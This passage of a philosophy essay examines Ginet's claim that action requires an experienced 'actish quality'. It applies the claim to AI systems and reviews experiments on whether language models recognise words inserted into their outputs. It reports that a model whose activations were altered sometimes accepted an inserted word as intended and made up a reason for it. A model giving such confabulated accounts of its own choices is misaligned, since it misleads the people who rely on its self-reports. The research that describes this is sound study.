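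Ginet can also explain why the patient isn't acting. The hand's movement doesn't seem to the patient like something they make happen, so the patient hasn't willed it. This is one of the better cases for his criterion, because the criterion fits both what patients say and how they behave.

But the hand's movements don't feel like the patient's own doing, and they also don't respond to the patient's beliefs and intentions. Either fact could explain why they aren't the patient's actions. Davis, who doesn't think volition requires experience, could also say that the patient didn't will them, because whatever moved the hand didn't cause the patient to believe that he or she was acting. To tell whether the feeling or the responsiveness matters more, we need cases in which a person has only one of them.

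| Case | Does it answer to the person's beliefs and intentions? | Does it feel like the person's doing? | Is it natural to call it the person's action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a cup | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An anarchic hand's movement | No | No | No |
| Saying "Thursday" because of the surgeon's electrode | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Shepherd's steps on a long walk | Yes | No, by his account | Yes |

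In these cases, whether we naturally call something an action depends more on its connection with the rest of the person's mind than on how it feels. This is evidence against Ginet, but it isn't conclusive, because the surgeon's electrode is imaginary and the last row relies on Shepherd's description of his own experience, which Ginet would dispute.

### Zombie action

Some philosophers and psychologists believe that much of what people do is "zombie action", meaning behaviour guided by systems outside awareness. Most of the evidence concerns vision, although the name suggests action with no experience at all. In the best-known case, brain damage left a woman called DF unable to say which way a slot was turned. When asked to draw it, she seemed to be guessing, yet she could turn her hand to the correct angle and post a card through it.

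DF's case doesn't show that people can will unconsciously. Unconscious vision of the slot's angle guided her action, but she may have been fully aware of performing it. She presumably knew that she was posting a card and could have refused to do it.

Shepherd rejects the strongest claims about zombie action, according to which conscious vision never guides movements already under way. In one study he discusses, people hit a ball towards a target that was part of a visual illusion. After they started to swing, the experimenters reversed the illusion so that the target seemed to move, and people adjusted how hard they hit the ball to match. In another, people picked up objects against a background that distorted their apparent size. The illusion affected their grip when they awkwardly used the thumb and ring finger, but not when they used the thumb and index finger as usual. So conscious vision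 may matter more for unfamiliar movements than for practised ones.

He also argues that the experience of trying helps control action. Robert Lansing and Robert Banzett gave four healthy volunteers a drug that paralysed them but left them awake. The volunteers tried as hard as they could to breathe in and to bend their thumbs. They were sure they had tried, but couldn't locate any feeling of force or effort in those muscles. One said all he had felt was a generalised "I'm trying to move".

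Since these volunteers couldn't feel their muscles doing anything, Shepherd thinks the brain can't put together the experience of trying from the results of a movement. He proposes that the brain activity underlying the experience is part of the activity that directs the action. This would help Ginet answer Mylopoulos, who thinks the experience of acting is a separate awareness of what one is doing. But the volunteers' reports don't rule out her view, because a person could be separately aware of trying even when no muscle moves.

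Shepherd's proposal also gives Ginet less than he needs. It implies that whenever the experience occurs, it is part of trying, but Shepherd allows for trying that isn't conscious, as on his long walks. If he is right, the actish quality could be part of many volitions without being what makes them actions.

### Looking for an unnoticed experience

Ginet's claim that the actish quality can be present unnoticed is reasonable in itself. People often notice a refrigerator's hum only when it stops, yet we would naturally say they could hear it all along. Ginet similarly expects people to notice the absence of volition more than its presence.

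But he can give the same answer whenever someone reports no experience of acting. Asking the woman at the crossing about her steps doesn't help much, because the question makes her attend to them. If she then finds the quality, it may not have been there before, and if she can't remember it from a moment ago, she may have forgotten it. Bayne mentions a similar case from David Armstrong, in which a long-distance lorry driver suddenly "comes to" and can't recall the last stretch of road. The driver may have been unaware of driving, or aware of it in a way that left no memory.

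Ginet's view is at least partly testable, though. If people notice when the actish quality disappears, they should be struck by movements that lack it, as patients with an anarchic hand are. Shepherd also noticed that something was missing when his legs seemed to move by themselves. This supports Ginet's claim about what people notice, but counts against his claim that every voluntary step has the quality.

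He makes a more exact prediction in *Volition*. If he had taken a much longer step, he says, his experience of taking it would have differed correspondingly, whether or not he was attending to it. Experimenters could test this by getting people to change a movement without realising it.

Shepherd and Mylopoulos describe an experiment that seems close to a case of volition without experience. People reached for a target that jumped, and said "tah!" as soon as they noticed the jump. Their hands had begun to change course more than 300 milliseconds earlier. But the participants reported only when they noticed the jump, so they may have experienced willing the new direction before they knew the reason for it. To test Ginet's prediction, the experimenters would have to ask them what it was like to move their hands.

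If people in such an experiment insisted that they had felt no change in what they were doing, Ginet could still reply that his prediction covers only the features of a movement that a person voluntarily determines, and that the correction wasn't one of them. But he compares willing to steering a car with a wheel, which suggests that willing should correct the course of a hand. Each correction he treats as involuntary therefore reduces the role that this comparison gives to volition.

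He could also borrow Rosenthal's distinction between having a quality and being conscious of it, and say that a volition can have the actish quality even when its subject isn't conscious of it at all. The woman at the crossing could then have willed every step, and nothing she reported would count against this. But Ginet introduced the quality as a way an event seems to its subject, and an event that doesn't seem any way to her can't seem as if she makes it happen.

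## What the two accounts imply for AI systems

### From the actish quality to a system that never acts

Suppose a company runs a computer program that plans its deliveries. The program books vans, writes to customers and reorganises the whole week when a driver falls ill. Suppose also that it has no experience, so nothing ever seems any way to it. Ginet's criterion then leads to a striking conclusion:

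1. Every action is a simple mental act, or something an agent does by performing one or more such acts.
2. A simple mental event is an act only if it has the actish quality.
3. The actish quality is experienced, because it is a way the event seems to its subject.
4. Nothing seems any way to a system without experience, so no event in such a system has the actish quality.
5. Therefore a system without experience never acts, however capable its behaviour.

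The first three steps are Ginet's own view, and the fourth only explains what it means to have no experience. Even if the program were improved so that it never sent a van to the wrong address, it would be no closer to acting.

Ginet can still count booking the vans as the action of the manager who typed the instructions, because she willed to press the keys and got the vans booked by pressing them. If the program ordered forty vans by mistake, she caused that too, though unintentionally, as the man in the cinema caused a divorce. This description is fairly natural when a program does one simple thing, but less so when it has run for days and settled hundreds of matters she never thought about.

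The argument is about systems without experience, and it leaves open whether any particular AI system is one. Experience would also not be enough for action. A system that had a sensation whenever a message arrived would still never act if its own replies seemed to it to come unbidden, like the word that comes into the woman's head while she is washing up.

### Why a body would make no difference

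Silent speech needs no movement, so Ginet's reason for excluding the delivery program isn't that it has no body. A program with no moving parts would act if it could silently say a word the way a person does. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, likewise sees no reason in principle why an AI system would have to acquire bodily agency before mental agency, as humans and other animals do.

A body wouldn't be enough to give an AI system volitions in Ginet's sense either. When a warehouse robot lifts a box, its control signal might specify the gripper, an upward force of 40 to 42 newtons and a direction within two degrees of vertical. Sensors adjust the signal many times a second, so it guides the lift as well as starting it. An engineer could even imitate the self-reference in Ginet's formula by making the robot check that its own signal, and not a passing forklift, raised the box. The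 signal would then have nearly everything Ginet finds in a volition to lift a cup of tea, but it wouldn't be a volition unless it seemed to the robot as if it made the box go up.

The amount of computation in an AI system does not rule out simple mental acts. A long series of calculations could lie behind such an act, just as a long series of events among nerve cells may lie behind saying a word silently to oneself.

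Wong separates the question of whether a system can act at all from the question of which parts of its behaviour are actions. Philosophers seldom ask the first question about healthy adults, but Wong thinks we must answer it for AI systems before we can make progress on the second. We can already distinguish an output that a system produces through learning from one caused by a circuit glitch. Wong points out that this distinction doesn't show that the system is active in any substantial way, even though it looks a little like the contrast between saying "Thursday" and having the word come to mind. Ginet would agree, and he would use the actish quality to answer both questions.

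### The same argument with McCann's mark

McCann's mark of action is that the agent means to perform the act. If we use this mark instead of Ginet's actish quality, whether the argument still works depends on what it is to mean to do something.

If intrinsic intentionality is a felt quality of deciding, the same argument applies. The delivery program may select van 7, but it can't mean to, because selecting the van doesn't feel like anything to the program.

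If only conscious thought can include meaning to decide, the program is excluded for a slightly different reason. Its record "van 7" might still be about a van because of its connection with the vans or how people interpret it, but McCann can't allow a willing to get its direction from something else. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report on whether AI systems might matter morally, describes a similar disagreement about beliefs and desires. On one view, a system has them if it has states that perform the right functions. On another, performing those functions may also have to feel like something to the system.

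If a system can mean to do something without any experience, the third step fails, and lack of experience doesn't prevent a system from acting. But McCann also thinks willing is spontaneous. The delivery program's earlier state and the messages it receives normally determine what it does next, so its selections wouldn't be acts. Adding chance wouldn't make them acts either. Language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of writing to predict and produce text, often pick each word partly at random, but a random pick is no more spontaneous in McCann's sense than the decay of a radium atom. On this reading, McCann probably still has to exclude most software, but his reason doesn't depend on experience and would also exclude people if determinism is true.

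### Planning, reasons and consciousness

Many philosophers who have recently written about artificial agency would reject Ginet's criterion. Patrick Butlin argues that some AI systems already act for reasons. He has in mind systems that learn by reinforcement, a kind of training that rewards some results more than others. Dung explains in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that Butlin's argument concerns systems that represent the likely results of each possible action and the value of each result.

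Suppose a robot at a junction has a 90 per cent chance of reaching its charger if it turns left, and an 80 per cent chance of finding a parcel if it turns right. If it values the charger at 10 and the parcel at 5, turning left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and turning right is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, so it turns left. Once its battery is full, the charger is worth only 1, so turning left is worth 0.9 and the robot immediately starts turning right. A simpler robot, which had learned only that turning left at this junction brings good results, would keep turning left until it had learned otherwise from poor results. Butlin thinks the first robot acts on facts that count in favour of what it does, given its goals.

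Dung thinks that acting for reasons in the full sense takes more than this. The brain also calculates how to steer a person's hand, but the person can't reflect on or experience those calculations, so they don't seem to be the person's own reasons. Bayne deals with a similar problem by requiring consciousness. Dung instead proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, endorsing some and rejecting others.

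This ability is one of five dimensions along which Dung compares agents. The others are pursuing goals, operating and learning without help, affecting the world directly, and planning ahead. None of the five requires experience by definition, so we can conceive of a being that scores as high as possible on all of them and experiences nothing. Dung leaves open whether such a being could exist.

Dung defines agency without mentioning consciousness for two reasons. Consciousness is hard to investigate, so including it would make agents equally hard to identify. Leaving it out also lets scientists use agency to explain differences between animals and AI systems that consciousness doesn't explain. These are good reasons for wanting such a concept, but they don't show that Ginet is wrong. It is hard to tell whether a crab feels pain, yet we shouldn't redefine pain to make the question easier. Ginet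 wants to know how saying a word differs from having it come to mind, and the difference may be hard to detect in others.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues more directly that consciousness isn't required for action or for other capacities needed for moral agency, such as responding to moral reasons. Semler lists Himma as an opponent, who holds that deliberation and understanding do require it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) extends the point to freedom, arguing that a system could have intentions, alternatives and control over its actions, and so have free will, without experiencing anything. This conclusion doesn't count against Ginet, because it depends on deliberately "thin" definitions, which leave out as many disputed assumptions as possible, including his claim that action is experienced. Ginet also requires free actions to be uncaused, which gives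 him another reason to deny that such a system is free.

Some philosophers doubt that present AI systems are agents for reasons unrelated to experience. In *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore deny that current systems have genuine agency, partly because they operate within rigid boundaries. In an abstract on PhilPeople, Butlin finds it far from obvious that "language agents", which combine a language model with other software, are agents, because they choose what to do by querying the model. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that AI agents seem to lack genuine agency because they aren't known to have mental states such as beliefs and desires. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because AI agents could have such states without our knowing it. Better engineering might resolve the first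 two doubts, but it would resolve Ginet's only if it produced experience.

### Whether the conclusion counts against Ginet

A critic could reverse the argument and say that the delivery program obviously acts, so a theory that denies this must be false.

But people readily see agency, even in moving geometric shapes, as Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found in a 1944 experiment that Wong mentions. The delivery program does far more than a moving triangle, but the fact that it seems to act is still weak evidence that it acts. Someone who already accepts Ginet's criterion can reasonably say that "the program booked the vans" is just a convenient way of talking.

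The critic can make a better case by starting with people. Shepherd's steps on a long walk, which didn't feel like his doing, and the word produced by the surgeon's electrode suggest that something is an action when it responds to the person's beliefs and aims. The program's bookings respond to its information and goals in a similar way, since it changes the bookings when a driver falls ill. If this responsiveness makes Shepherd's steps actions, we need some other reason not to count the bookings as actions.

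Ginet could reply that Shepherd is a conscious person who set out on his walk deliberately, while the program has never experienced anything. That difference might matter, but it is between Shepherd and the program, not between his steps and its bookings. Ginet's criterion requires each act to have the actish quality itself, so he can't count the steps as actions just because a conscious person took them.

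### Replacing the feeling with a function

Someone sympathetic to Ginet might keep the actish quality's function but drop the requirement that it be felt. The quality presumably helps people tell what they are doing from what is happening to them, and so correct their mistakes and decide what to do next. If an unfelt state had the same function in an AI system, we could call that state the mark of action.

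Treating the mark of volition as functional would let a system without experience act, but it would change Ginet's theory a great deal. A state has a function because of what it responds to and what it brings about, so a functional mark wouldn't lie in the event itself, where Ginet wanted it. The revised theory would resemble the causal theory. On that theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the capacity to act consists in having the right functional organisation, in which suitable mental states would cause suitable behaviour.

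We would also have to decide which matters, producing a word or recognising it as one's own, since experimenters can separate the two in language models.

### Words put in a model's mouth

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models can tell their own outputs from words that someone else has inserted. He worked at Anthropic, which makes the models. In each trial, he gave the model a sentence and asked what word it thought of. Before it could respond, he filled in its answer with a random word, such as "bread". He then asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The model typically replied that it was an accident.

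The model might reach this verdict just by rereading the conversation and inferring that "bread" was an unlikely answer. To test this, Lindsey altered the model's internal activity. He recorded the activity just before the model responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for a hundred other words, which left a pattern that roughly represents bread. He then added this pattern to the model's activity while it processed the original sentence, before the inserted answer.

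The model now more often accepted "bread" as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, and neither did adding the right pattern after the inserted answer. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested. So whether the model accepted a word as intended depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared, as one would expect if it compared the word with something like an earlier intention.

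In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found stronger evidence of such a comparison in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but began the model's answer with "Haggis is". They then asked it whether someone had supplied those words. Across five topics on which it reliably detected such insertions, it gave the answer "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. Next, they replaced its stored record of the question with the record it would have had if asked to describe haggis. The probability fell to 0.16 for one topic and below 0.01 for the other four. They could also make the model report that an answer it had freely chosen was prefilled.

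These swaps worked even after the model had finished its answer, as long as it hadn't yet begun to assess that answer. The model seems to make the comparison only when it has to report on an insertion. This makes it hard to treat the recognition as a functional version of the actish quality, because if saying a word is an action, it is already one when the speaker says it, whether or not anyone asks about it later.

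G. and Lindsey also found that models given further training to act as assistants predict the next word with much more certainty when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's, partly because they keep track of how surprising each new word is. This recalls Wittgenstein's remark that voluntary movement goes with an absence of surprise. But a model's predictions also become more certain when it continues a passage it has memorised from someone else, just as the woman whose physiotherapist lifts her arm isn't surprised when it rises.

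Other studies suggest that models rely on several kinds of clue. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that went against the preferences Claude Opus 4.5 normally expressed. When asked, the model identified 9 to 35 per cent of the insertions, depending on how they were made, and never disowned its own text in these tests. But differences in style affected whether it noticed an insertion, as did hidden formatting in some other tests. By contrast, the woman who says "Thursday" to herself doesn't have to examine the word's style to know that she said it.

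Lindsey's trials with "bread" show why recognition can't be enough for action. Once he had added the pattern, the model might accept the word as its own, even though he had put the word there himself. If recognising a word as one's own made it an action, "bread" would be the model's action. We could avoid this result by requiring that the earlier intention produce the word, but then we would be adopting the causal theory.

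### Why the experiments don't reveal a feeling

Lindsey's results could support a functional mark because they show what the model's verdict depends on. They don't show that producing a word feels like anything to the model. A mechanism that compared a word with an earlier internal state would give the same verdicts whether or not the model had any experience. Lindsey notes that his results don't directly address the question of subjective experience.

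Asking the model wouldn't settle the matter either. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) suggests that finding out how an agent feels requires a theory of conscious experience, unless the agent is willing to tell us. But language models learn from text in which people describe what they meant to do, so they could produce such descriptions without having similar experiences. And if a model explains why it chose "bread" when it didn't choose it, we can't rely on its description of what choosing is like.

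If a theory like Rosenthal's were right, a mental state would be conscious only when its subject had a further thought about it. The experiments could then bear indirectly on experience by providing evidence that models represent their own states. In another test, Lindsey looked for such evidence by adding a pattern for some concept and asking whether the model noticed an "injected thought". At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, with no false alarms in 100 trials without a pattern.

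Attempts to repeat this test on models that anyone can download have had mixed results. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports signs of the same ability in a 32-billion-parameter model and two larger ones. But *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a LessWrong post, reports no successes in 400 trials on a much larger model. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), find that models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify the concept.

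Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models recognise the interference as interference. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, without anyone directly altering its internal activity. Four models often reported an injected thought in these trials too, so they may have been detecting that something was odd, not that someone had changed their internal states. As Singh and colleagues point out, a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too high. The rule might be very accurate, but it wouldn't involve a thought about anything. So even on a theory like Rosenthal's, these tests are not yet good evidence of experience.

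### Limiting the theory to people

Ginet's examples are about people, so he could say that his criterion applies only to them. The delivery program would then fall outside his account. Supporters of the causal theory sometimes limit their claim in a similar way, saying that explaining action by beliefs, desires and intentions accounts for one important kind of agency, and that simpler organisms may have another.

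The restriction is a problem for Ginet because he set out to find the mark of action. Flapping is how birds fly, but it isn't what makes something flight, since most aeroplanes fly without it. Someone who studied only birds could miss this. Similarly, if programs can act without the actish quality, that quality might be only a feature of human action, and we would still want to know what human actions and the programs' actions have in common.

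It would be less arbitrary for Ginet to limit his theory to beings with experience. It would then cover dogs, babies and any AI system that turned out to be conscious. But he would still have to explain why experience is essential to action in these beings if others can act without it.

### Action without a will

Ginet could instead accept that a system without experience never acts in his sense, but add that it acts in a weaker one. Hyman offers the broadest sense available in *Three Fallacies about Action*. He thinks that to act is to cause a change, which requires neither a will nor an intention, so the sun acts when it melts butter and soap acts when it cleans a plate. He calls it "absurdly provincial" to think that only human beings act.

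Part of Hyman's argument is that "build" means the same when Paul builds a shed as when wasps build a nest, so building something does not necessarily involve intention. We assume that Paul knew what he was doing because we know what people are like, not because the verb implies it. By the same reasoning, "the program booked the vans" could be literally true even if the program had no intentions.

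This makes it easy for an AI system to act, but only because it makes it easy for everything else. The delivery program would act in the same sense as the sun, whereas people who call the program an agent usually mean that it pursues goals. Dung's minimal sense of agency is more useful. A chess program has it, because we can predict its moves by supposing that it is trying to capture the queen, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep trying to bring about any state of affairs. Ginet could agree that the delivery program is an agent in this sense without changing his account of volition.

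Ginet has more reason to resist Hyman's definition as an account of what action is. Hyman sets aside cases such as running through a tune in one's head, because his definition isn't designed for them. So it covers the sun melting butter but not Ginet's clearest example of an action, a woman silently saying "Thursday". If someone shows that an AI system causes changes in the world, Ginet can agree and still ask whether the system ever does anything in the way the woman says the word.
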